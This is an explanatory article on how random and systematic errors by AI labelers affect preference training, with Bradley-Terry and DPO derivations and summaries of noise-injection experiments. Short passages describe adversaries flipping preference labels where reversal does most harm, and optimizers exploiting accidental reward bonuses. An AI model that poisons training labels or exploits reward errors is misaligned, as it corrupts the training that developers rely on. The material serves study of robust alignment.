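# Random and systematic errors of AI labelers and their effects on preference training

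## When is a labeler's error random and when is it systematic?

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between responses. It comes after developers have trained the model on a large body of text and fine-tuned it on written examples of good answers. They take two responses to the same prompt, get a label marking the better one, and adjust the model to make responses like it more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), comparisons are appealing because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or safety rarely have a single correct text for a model to imitate.

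A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. In one pair that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a current source. The human annotator chose the second response, which is more accurate but also longer and more guarded. The label does not record which of these differences led the annotator to choose it.

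Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use an AI labeler (or judge), a language model that decides which of two responses is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. The labeler receives instructions, a text and two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2. The researchers take the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescale them into a preference, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They estimated that human annotation costs more than ten times as much as AI labeling. When they trained one summarization model on AI labels and another on human labels, human evaluators preferred each to the other half of the time. Some developers ask for scores instead of choices. The developers of the LLM-jp-4 models had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score several responses to each prompt, mostly on a scale from 1 to 10, and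 built pairs from responses whose scores were far apart (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

A textbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Noise and bias correspond roughly to random and systematic error.

### From labels to a trained policy

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

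$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

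The older route from labels to a trained model has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that returns a single score. If $y_w$ is the response that the label marks as preferred and $y_l$ the other, fitting means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the language model itself, to write responses that score highly. Pushing the score up without restraint would carry the policy towards texts unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

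$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

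with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A reward lead of 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ thus multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^2$, about 7.4. The formula works the same way on a lead that reflects quality and on one that reflects a labeling mistake.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, now usually called DPO. They solved the closed form for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

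$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad u_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The term $u_\theta(y)$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a response above its starting value, and $\beta\,u_\theta(y)$ serves as the reward. Each update raises the probability of the response labeled as preferred and lowers that of the other, most strongly on pairs that the current policy ranks against the label. This weighting helps when the label is right, but a pair gets the same heavy weight when the label is wrong and the policy's ranking is right, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the label is correct.

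### What makes an error random

An AI labeler's errors are usually judged against human preference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI judge prefers a response and the probability that a human does. The comparison must use probabilities because human labels vary too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when one response's reward is higher by 1, 27% of labels still favor the other response, even if every label is recorded correctly.

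Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, keep the two sources of variation apart. In their model a true preference first arises according to Bradley-Terry, and then, with a fixed probability, the record of it comes out the wrong way round. An error is random when

$$P(\text{flip} \mid x, y_1, y_2, \text{true preference}) = \varepsilon,$$

with the same flip rate $\varepsilon$, below one half, for every pair. Once it is settled which response is truly better, nothing further about the prompt or the responses changes the chance of a mistake. If $p$ is the true probability that the first response wins, the labels show it winning with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. At a flip rate of 20%, a true probability of 90% appears as 74%. It has moved towards an even split without crossing it, and for that reason the ranking of responses can survive random flips.

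An error is systematic when the chance of a flipped label depends on features of the prompt or the responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for verifiers, the programs or models that mark answers right or wrong during reinforcement learning. It points out that random error rates stay constant whatever the policy writes, while the rate of a systematic error can rise or fall as the policy learns to produce or avoid the outputs that trigger it. An error rate measured before training can therefore become out of date during training.

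### Four departures from random error

Systematic errors vary widely, so knowing that an error is systematic tells us little about how much damage it does. At least four patterns should be considered separately: flips concentrated on pairs of responses that are close in quality, directional bias, blind spots on some kinds of prompt, and flips that an adversary chooses.

Labelers can be expected to err most often when two responses are nearly equal in quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), a study of label noise in public preference datasets, describes error that varies in this way as typical of preference data, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. In the noise model of *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), labels are more likely to be flipped the closer a response is to the boundary between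 preferred and rejected responses. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), which trains simulated robots from comparisons of their movements, uses several versions of this kind of noise. In one, the flip probability depends on how similar the two movements are, and in another, every label is flipped if the estimated difference in reward falls below a threshold.

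Errors whose rate varies with the difficulty of the pair are not strictly random, but they need not favor either side. Li and colleagues assume that the flip probability stays the same when the two items trade places. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) predicts each pair's flip probability from features that include the two responses' average length and the absolute difference in length. Its formula can represent a labeler that errs more often when the lengths differ greatly, but not one that errs towards the longer response, because no feature records which response is which. The term "feature-dependent" is used both for noise that favors neither side, as in Li and colleagues, and for flips that pull the result in one direction, as in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026).

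Directional bias is a systematic error that favors one value of a feature, such as the longer or the warmer response. The judge model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes it explicit by adding terms to Bradley-Terry. With response $a$ shown before response $b$, one can write the chance that the judge picks $a$ as

$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c^\top (f_a - f_b) + \kappa\big),$$

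where $\theta$ stands for quality, $f$ for observable features such as length, and $\kappa$ for a constant preference for whatever comes first. A positive entry in $c$ for length means that extra words can make up for missing quality. For someone fitting a reward to such labels, according to *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), the relevant issue is how the judge's discrepancies line up with the features that make up the reward. In the case of length, take the judge's excess probability for one response over the human probability, multiply it by that response's excess length, and average over all pairs. Discrepancies that cancel in this average exert no direct pull on the reward for length. Discrepancies that add up do, and collecting more labels from the same judge only estimates the wrong reward more precisely.

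*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion about human annotators who label under stress. Shifts in their judgment average out if they are independent and centered on a stable preference, but persistent shifts in the same direction remain even when the annotators work independently. An AI labeler's errors have even less chance to cancel, because one model with the same habits may label the entire dataset. Selecting pairs with large score gaps, which the LLM-jp-4 developers looked for, should remove many close calls but doesn't solve the problem, because a judge that overrates long answers will produce large gaps between long and short ones. The developers evidently considered length, since they instructed the judge not to penalize differences in the length of the reasoning.

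Position bias, the habit of favoring whichever response comes first, often causes random errors even though it looks directional, because position belongs to the presentation of a pair and not to either response. Suppose a labeler errs on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 30% when it comes second. If the order is random, every pair has the same 20% risk of error, so the errors are random by the definition above. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves the general equivalence. The result is slightly different with the constant $\kappa$ in the judge model, because position bias then has more effect when the responses are closer in quality. At $\kappa = 2$ and no feature bias, a response with a quality lead of 1 wins 61% of the time on average over both orders, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry alone. The drop is the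 same whichever response has the lead. Lee and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the two results. This precaution matters most when the order is not random, since position bias becomes a bias towards one model's style if a dataset always lists that model's answers first.

A blind spot is a kind of prompt on which the labeler lacks what it needs to judge. Li and colleagues give a visual example, a pair of scenes in which the detail that matters is a barely visible soccer ball. A comparable case in text would be a labeler that cannot follow one language or check one type of proof. The overall error rate can hide such a gap. A labeler that is wrong on 80 of 100 pairs in an unfamiliar language and right on 900 others has an error rate of only 8%. Within that language, however, 80% of its labels are wrong, so the flip rate there exceeds the one-half limit on which the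 random-error model depends. If it had guessed at random on those 100 pairs, its labels for that language would have been uninformative but not misleading.

An adversary who can alter labels can flip them on the pairs where reversal does the most harm, so a small share of flipped labels can do much more damage than the same share of random errors. Xu and colleagues mention malicious alteration as one source of noise in human feedback, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) is about such attacks.

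### Two labelers with the same accuracy

Suppose the longer response is better in exactly 500 of 1,000 preference pairs. Labeler A reverses an average of 200 labels at random. Labeler B makes 200 errors, all on pairs in which the worse response is longer. Labeler C labels 600 pairs correctly and guesses at random on the other 400, which are close, so it also makes 200 errors on average. The longer response is better in half of those close pairs.

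| Labeler | Correct labels | Errors where the longer response is better | Errors where the shorter response is better | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random flips | 800 | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 500 times |
| B, errs only towards length | 800 | 0 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 700 times |
| C, coin toss on close pairs | 800 | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 500 times |

All three labelers are 80% accurate, but their labels differ in how often the longer response wins. A Bradley-Terry model with length as its only feature would give the longer response a bonus equal to the logarithm of its odds of winning. For A and C that bonus is $\ln(500/500) = 0$, which is correct. For B it is $\ln(700/300)$, or about 0.85, even though length is unrelated to quality in these pairs.

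Labeler C also shows that errors caused by difficulty can favor a feature. If the shorter response is better in 300 of the 400 close pairs, the coin produces about 150 errors towards length and 50 away from it, and the longer response wins about 600 times. The labels favor length even though the labeler has no preference for it, because the shorter response happens to be better in most of the close pairs.

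Luo and colleagues measured how each kind of error affects the trained policy in simulations where the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the fitted weights can be compared with the true ones. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The weights that ordinary DPO recovered differed in direction from the true weights by an average of 0.38 radians under random flips and 0.59 under feature-dependent flips, compared with about 0.15 in both designs when the labels were correct. The simulated reward is far simpler than a language model's, so these angles are better evidence of which kind of error does more harm than of how large the effect is in practice.

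## Why does a Bradley-Terry fit keep the right ranking under random label flips?

Under random flips, a response that truly wins a comparison with probability $p$ wins in the labels with probability $q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. This is the sum of two cases: a true win with a correct label, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)p$, and a true loss with a reversed label, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-p)$. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

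$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so $q$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$. At a flip rate of 20%, a true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.56, and 0.90 becomes 0.74. With enough labels, the majority on every pair still favors the better response.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on flipped labels. That policy's preference probability differs from the true one by $2\varepsilon\,|p-\tfrac12|$, which is 0.16 for the 90% pair and 0.04 for the 60% pair. The paper concludes that DPO does not tolerate noise. This is correct if the aim is to recover the true probabilities, but the formula also implies that DPO still ranks each pair correctly.

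The labels alone are not enough to tell whether the flip rate is below one half. A labeler with a flip rate of 20% and one with a flip rate of 80% produce the same pattern of labels if their underlying true preferences are reversed. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate a flip rate from comparisons, notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half. Anyone who relies on the majority has to assume that the labeler is right more than half the time, or check some of its labels.

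### Smaller rewards and a ceiling

Bradley-Terry sets the reward gap between two responses equal to the log-odds that the first wins, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is its win probability. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 20\%$, the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05 when $q = 90\%$, a loss of more than half, and from 0.41 to 0.24 when $q = 60\%$, a loss of about 40%. Random flips multiply very small gaps by about $1-2\varepsilon$, here 0.6, and shrink larger gaps proportionally more.

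There is also a ceiling. Even a response that truly always wins collects only a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels, so no pair can show log-odds above

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%. A true gap of 5 appears as 1.36 and a true gap of 10 as 1.39, so the labels barely distinguish a clearly better response from an overwhelmingly better one. The limit applies to any fitted gap that matches the labels of its own pair. When several pairs share scores, a gap can exceed it. If three responses are so far apart that every comparison splits 80 to 20, the best fit puts 0.97 between neighbors and 1.94 between the first and the last.

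*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) describes a method that protects annotators' privacy by deliberately flipping labels at random at a known rate, so that no single label reveals with certainty what its annotator preferred. The method keeps each label with probability $\sigma(b)$, where $b$ is the "privacy budget". Substituting the resulting flip rate into the expression above gives a ceiling of exactly $b$ on the log-odds.

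The loss of scale changes the trained policy because the closed-form solution depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward gap by 0.6 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 0.6, so random flips act much like a stronger KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives two responses equal probability, training on correct labels raises the better response in the 90% pair to 90%, while training on labels with 20% flips raises it to 74%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.6 to compensate would restore the 60% pair almost exactly, but it would raise the better response in the 90% pair only to 85%, because the flips shrank that pair's reward gap by a larger factor.

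### From pairs to a ranking

A reward model must give each response a single score, and these scores can be wrong even if the majority label is correct for every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the log-odds are 0.57 for A against B, 0.57 for B against C, and 0.99 for A against C. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A against C would have to be the sum of the other two, 1.14. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can match a set of log-odds exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Here they add up to 0.15, so the labels no longer follow any Bradley-Terry model after the flips, and the formula of Liang and colleagues cannot hold for all three pairs at once.

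The misfit is small in this example. If the labeler compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit has a score gap of 0.52 between neighbors and 1.04 between A and C. Its predicted win rates are off by about one percentage point, and it ranks the items correctly.

With equal numbers of comparisons, the order is always right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This is because the best fit reproduces each response's total number of wins, and a higher score always implies a higher predicted total. Random flips with probability $\varepsilon$ change an average share $s$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)s$, which moves every share towards one half without changing the order of the responses.

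The fit can get the ranking wrong when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose the labeler never compares A with C directly, and a fourth response D, with a true reward of 2.2, is compared only with C. The fit places A at $0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14$ above C and D at 1.05 above C. It ranks A above D, although D is better and every majority in the data is correct. Longer chains can produce larger errors. Five steps of 1 add up to 2.85 in the fit, which is more than any response compared only with C can score, however good it is. These errors require several linked comparisons on one prompt. Many preference datasets have just two responses per prompt, so the only ranking to preserve within a prompt is that of a single pair.

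Errors whose rate varies from pair to pair can reverse a ranking even when every pair is compared equally often. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. The labels favor A over both B and C 60% of the time, but they favor B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easier to notice. B's average win share is 64% and A's is 60%, so the fit puts B first. Random flips cannot produce this pattern from preferences that follow Bradley-Terry.

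Real comparisons also don't fit a single set of scores exactly. Xing analyzed 15,001 human votes between chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public website, and found more cyclic structure than sampling noise would explain, but the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Random flips would produce this kind of deviation, but so would pooling votes from people with different tastes.

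### The direction of a linear fit

A reward model is useful because it can use features to score responses that no labeler has compared. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it is logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses in each pair. The model's ranking of responses depends only on the direction of the fitted weights, meaning the relative importance of each feature, and not on their overall size.

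When labels are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the true chance of a label is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(\cdot)$, but the regression assumes plain $\sigma(\cdot)$. *Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* (2023) summarizes a 1989 result by Li and Duan that, under certain conditions, many estimators that assume the wrong curve still recover the true weights up to a constant factor. Luo and colleagues apply this result to preference labels. If flips are independent of the features, the flip rate is below one half, and the feature differences are rotationally symmetric, then with unlimited data the fitted weights are smaller than the true weights but point in exactly the same direction.

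The argument for the direction relies on symmetry. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) gives a short proof of the central step. Once the features are rotated so that the first axis lies along the true weights, the label depends only on the position along that axis. At each position, positive and negative values on every other axis are equally common, so the label has no average relation to them. The proof also covers elliptical distributions, in which some features vary more than others or are correlated.

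Text features have no particular reason to be symmetric in this way. Randomizing the order of the two responses makes the differences symmetric around zero, which is a much weaker property. Without the stronger property, a fit can fail badly. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a 2010 theorem by Long and Servedio: for any flip rate between zero and one half, there are data on which minimizing a convex loss fails to reach nontrivial accuracy. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) lists logistic regression among the affected methods and adds that the data can be perfectly separable when the labels are correct.

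An example adapted from that construction shows the mechanism. Suppose people always prefer the higher-quality response, regardless of length. In a quarter of the pairs, the better response leads by 20 units of quality and the lengths are equal. In another quarter, it leads by 1 unit and is 5 units longer. In the remaining half, it leads by 1 unit and is 1 unit shorter. With correct labels, a logistic fit on quality and length ranks every pair correctly. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the best fit gives quality a weight of 0.08 and length 0.13, so it ranks the worse response higher in the last half of the pairs.

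The pairs with large quality leads cause the problem. A flipped label on one of them penalizes any weight on quality 20 times as heavily as a flipped label on one of the other pairs, so the fit keeps that weight low. Larger reward gaps would still fit the other pairs better, and weight on length can produce them, since the better response is longer on average. The fit therefore acquires a length bias from errors that were unrelated to length. The example is deliberately extreme, and how closely real preference data resemble it is an empirical question. A neural reward model can partly avoid the problem, since it need not give 20 units of quality 20 times the effect of one.

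In simulations by Luo and colleagues, random flips shrank the fitted weights, and rDPO, which adjusts the DPO loss for the flip rate, restored much of their lost size. It reduced the relative error (the distance between the fitted and true weights divided by the length of the true weights) from 0.632 under ordinary DPO to 0.406. The error in direction stayed at 0.38 radians, as one would expect if it came mainly from having too little information.

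### How many more labels random flips require

Flips bring the label frequencies closer to an even split, and a smaller departure from an even split takes more labels to detect. For two responses close in quality, the departure shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the same precision takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

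times as many.

| Flip rate | True 90% appears as | Ceiling on a pair's log-odds | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.85 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.41 | 25 times |

The number of labels needed to keep the right ranking rises slowly at first and then steeply as the flip rate grows. Going from 10% to 20% flips requires less than twice as many labels, and going from 30% to 40% requires four times as many. For pairs far apart in quality, the increase is even larger if the goal is to measure the size of the gap. If the better response would win 90% of comparisons without flips, measuring the gap at a 20% flip rate takes about 5.9 times as many labels as it would with no flips.

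No method of analysis can avoid needing more labels for close pairs when some labels are flipped. Xing derives a minimum number of independent labels for deciding which of two responses is better. If the better one truly wins 60% of the time and the decision may be wrong at most 5% of the time, the minimum is 20 labels without flips and 56 with 20% flips, again a ratio of 2.8. Asking the same AI labeler about the same pair again may not give an independent label, because it may reproduce the same error, so the additional labels should come from new pairs.

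Chowdhury and colleagues arrive at the same factor from the other side, by showing how many labels are sufficient. For rDPO with a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, and with responses that cover those features well, they bound the error in the policy's parameters after $n$ pairs by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

To keep this constant as the flip rate rises, $n$ must grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The bound applies to the true parameters, including their scale. Ordinary DPO would not recover them with any number of labels, because more data only makes its estimate of the shrunken rewards more precise. For neural policies, the bound has additional terms that do not vanish with more data.

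Random flips can reduce accuracy when the dataset is small. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, a network learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digit images to give larger digits higher scores. With the logistic loss, its accuracy on new pairs was 89.8% without added flips, 73.9% at a flip rate of 20% and 58.3% at 40%. By the rule for close pairs, 10,000 labels with 40% flips carry about as much information as 400 correct ones. The lost information probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the network went through the data a hundred times and could have started to memorize wrong labels.

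### What a correct order is worth

*On Symmetric Losses* also proves that if a learned reward $r$ ranks all responses as the true reward does, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. Training multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant. When the order is correct, this multiplier is larger for better responses, so probability moves from worse responses to better ones, whatever the exact rewards. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement, and the improvement can be much smaller than correct labels would have given.

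Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, go further and make the order the goal of reward modeling. They call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if, for any two responses,

$$\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) > 0.$$

Changing the rewards in a way that preserves this order does not affect the result of best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They hold that the same is true of optimization in general, but in training with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards determines how far the policy moves.

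Under their main guarantee, a model that agrees with almost all labels from a sufficiently accurate labeler will also agree with the true order on most pairs. Even to guarantee the right order on 75% of pairs, the model must match more than 99% of the labels. When 20% of labels are random flips, no model can match more than 80% of new ones. The guarantee therefore covers only nearly clean labels, and the case for order consistency under heavier random noise depends on the majority and Borda arguments.

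Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 experiments, some of which varied the quality of the labels. They used existing reward models as a substitute for the true reward and labeled 40,000 response pairs at each of six noise levels, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong. They then trained new reward models on these labels and used each to choose the best of 500 responses. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, Bradley-Terry models did better than classifiers that predict separately for each response whether it wins. As errors became more common, the quality of the chosen responses fell for both, but less for the classifiers.

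These results do not directly measure the effect of random flips. The simulated labeler chose the better response with probability $\sigma(k\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and a smaller $k$ means more noise, so its errors fell mostly on close pairs. Such labels still follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with every reward multiplied by $k$. Their choice probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 1, and their log-odds sum to zero around any cycle of comparisons. Random flips at the same overall error rate would also reverse labels on pairs with an obvious winner, and errors of that kind distorted the logistic fit in the quality and length example.

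## When do random label errors still harm the trained policy?

The majority argument holds only when each comparison, or others very like it, has many labels. Most datasets have one label per pair, so there is no majority to correct a flipped label, and training has to average over pairs that only resemble each other. Several groups have measured how well this works by flipping a chosen share of labels at random and training with ordinary losses.

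### Experiments with injected flips

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early systematic test on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter T5-Large model wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward and supplied the correct labels. The researchers flipped up to half of these labels, trained a policy on the result with DPO, and used the same 11-billion-parameter model to judge whether the policy wrote a better response than the model it started from.

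Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The number of labels needed also grows fastest in that range, from 25 times as many as with clean data at a flip rate of 40% to 100 times as many at 45%. The trained policy still beat its starting point more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but less than half the time at 50%, where the labels carry no information. If noise only weakened the training signal, the win rate would have stayed at 50%, so training on these labels made the policy worse.

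Gao and colleagues also tried errors concentrated on close pairs and errors produced by adding normally distributed noise to the reward scores. At equal error rates, all three types did about the same harm. But none of them favors a feature such as length, so the result provides little evidence about directional bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports results for both random and directional errors, using DPO on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The model's accuracy on test pairs was 63.3% without added flips, 62.9% with 20% random flips and 57.0% with 40%. When the flips depended on length, a 10% rate lowered accuracy to 51.7%.

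Newer measurements of the trained policy show a similar slope. In four series of DPO runs in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the win rate against the starting model was 72% to 85% without added flips, 65% to 80% with 20% flips, and 55% to 70% with 40%. On average, it fell by about 7 points over the first 20 points of noise and by another 10 over the next 20. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO's win rate against a policy trained on clean labels also fell steadily, from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%.

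The flip rates in such experiments can understate the actual error rates, because researchers often flip labels in datasets that already contain errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* cites an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset of assistant dialogues are wrong. If 25% are wrong at random and a researcher flips a random 20% of all labels, some flips correct errors, and the combined error rate is $0.25 + 0.20 - 2(0.25)(0.20) = 35\%$. Flipping 40% instead gives a combined rate of 45%.

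Studies of reward models often report less harm from random label errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The researchers called the datasets extremely noise invariant, but the share of best accuracy kept is a lenient measure, because random guessing also keeps much of it. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing keeps 71% of that, and a model that keeps 78.9% is right on only 55% of pairs.

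*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random label is still right about half the time, so randomizing 50% of labels corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 25%. At that level, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Randomizing 75%, equivalent to about 37.5% flips, lowered it to 72.2%. With 75% randomized, accuracy was still 87% on ordinary chat pairs but only 55% on chat pairs chosen to be difficult.

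Accuracy also leaves out much of what matters to a policy. It measures how often the better response in a pair gets the higher score, but not the size of the gap. Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels moved the models' predicted probabilities towards one half, as the theory predicts, but left most rankings unchanged. Accuracy is also measured on ordinary responses, whereas training pushes the policy towards responses with unusually high scores. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) flipped labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. In one version of their method, accuracy on test pairs rose slightly with the noise while the policy's win rate fell. These are not ordinary preference labels, so the result shows only that accuracy and win rate can diverge.

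### How random flips become a fixed error

When a labeler flips a preference label at random, the flipped label stays in the dataset, and a reward model fitted to that dataset turns it into a consistent error in how it scores responses.

Consider 100 pairs in which exactly one response contains a table. Suppose tables have nothing to do with quality, so the response with the table is better in 50 pairs and worse in the other 50. A labeler flips 20% of the labels at random. On average, 10 of the tables' wins become losses and 10 of their losses become wins, but the two numbers rarely match exactly. Their difference has a standard deviation of 4, so in a typical dataset tables win 54 times or 46 times. With 54 wins, a Bradley-Terry model with this one feature gives every table a bonus of $\ln(54/46) = 0.16$.

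The errors had no relation to tables, but the resulting bonus applies to every future response with a table. With $\beta = 0.1$, the closed-form policy multiplies the odds of such a response by about 5. Another round of labeling could equally have produced a penalty of the same size. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100, the typical bonus would be 0.016, which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.17. Limited data produce accidental bonuses and penalties even when every label is correct, because the better responses in a small sample will happen to share irrelevant features, and random flips make these accidental effects larger.

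A single small bonus does little damage, but responses have many features. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, each with 100 such pairs, about 30 would win at least 58 times by chance and earn a bonus of 0.32 or more. If the bonuses add up, a response with all 30 features gains almost 10 points of reward, while no single pair can show a gap above 1.39 at this flip rate. Ordinary test pairs would rarely reveal the problem, since hardly any response combines so many of the favored features. But an optimizer that tries many responses and keeps the high-scoring ones can find such combinations, or at least move towards them.

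The policy can exploit errors in the reward only if they stay the same each time a response is scored. If the reward contained a new random error each time, as it would with an answer-checking program that fails at random, no response would have a lasting advantage for the policy to discover. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can learn the same accidental preferences from label errors. An accidental preference for tables, for example, then directly makes the policy more likely to write them.

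### Choosing the best of many responses

A simple selection problem shows how much a fixed error in the learned reward can lower the quality of the response a model returns. Suppose a response's true quality $V$ and the error $X$ in its learned reward are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model writes 16 responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward, $U = V + X$.

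The largest of 16 standard normal values is 1.77 on average, so a perfect reward would improve quality by 1.77 standard deviations. The learned reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's score is $1.77 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.50$ on average. Quality and error contribute equally to this score, so the true gain is 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error. In general, an error with standard deviation $s$ divides the gain by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

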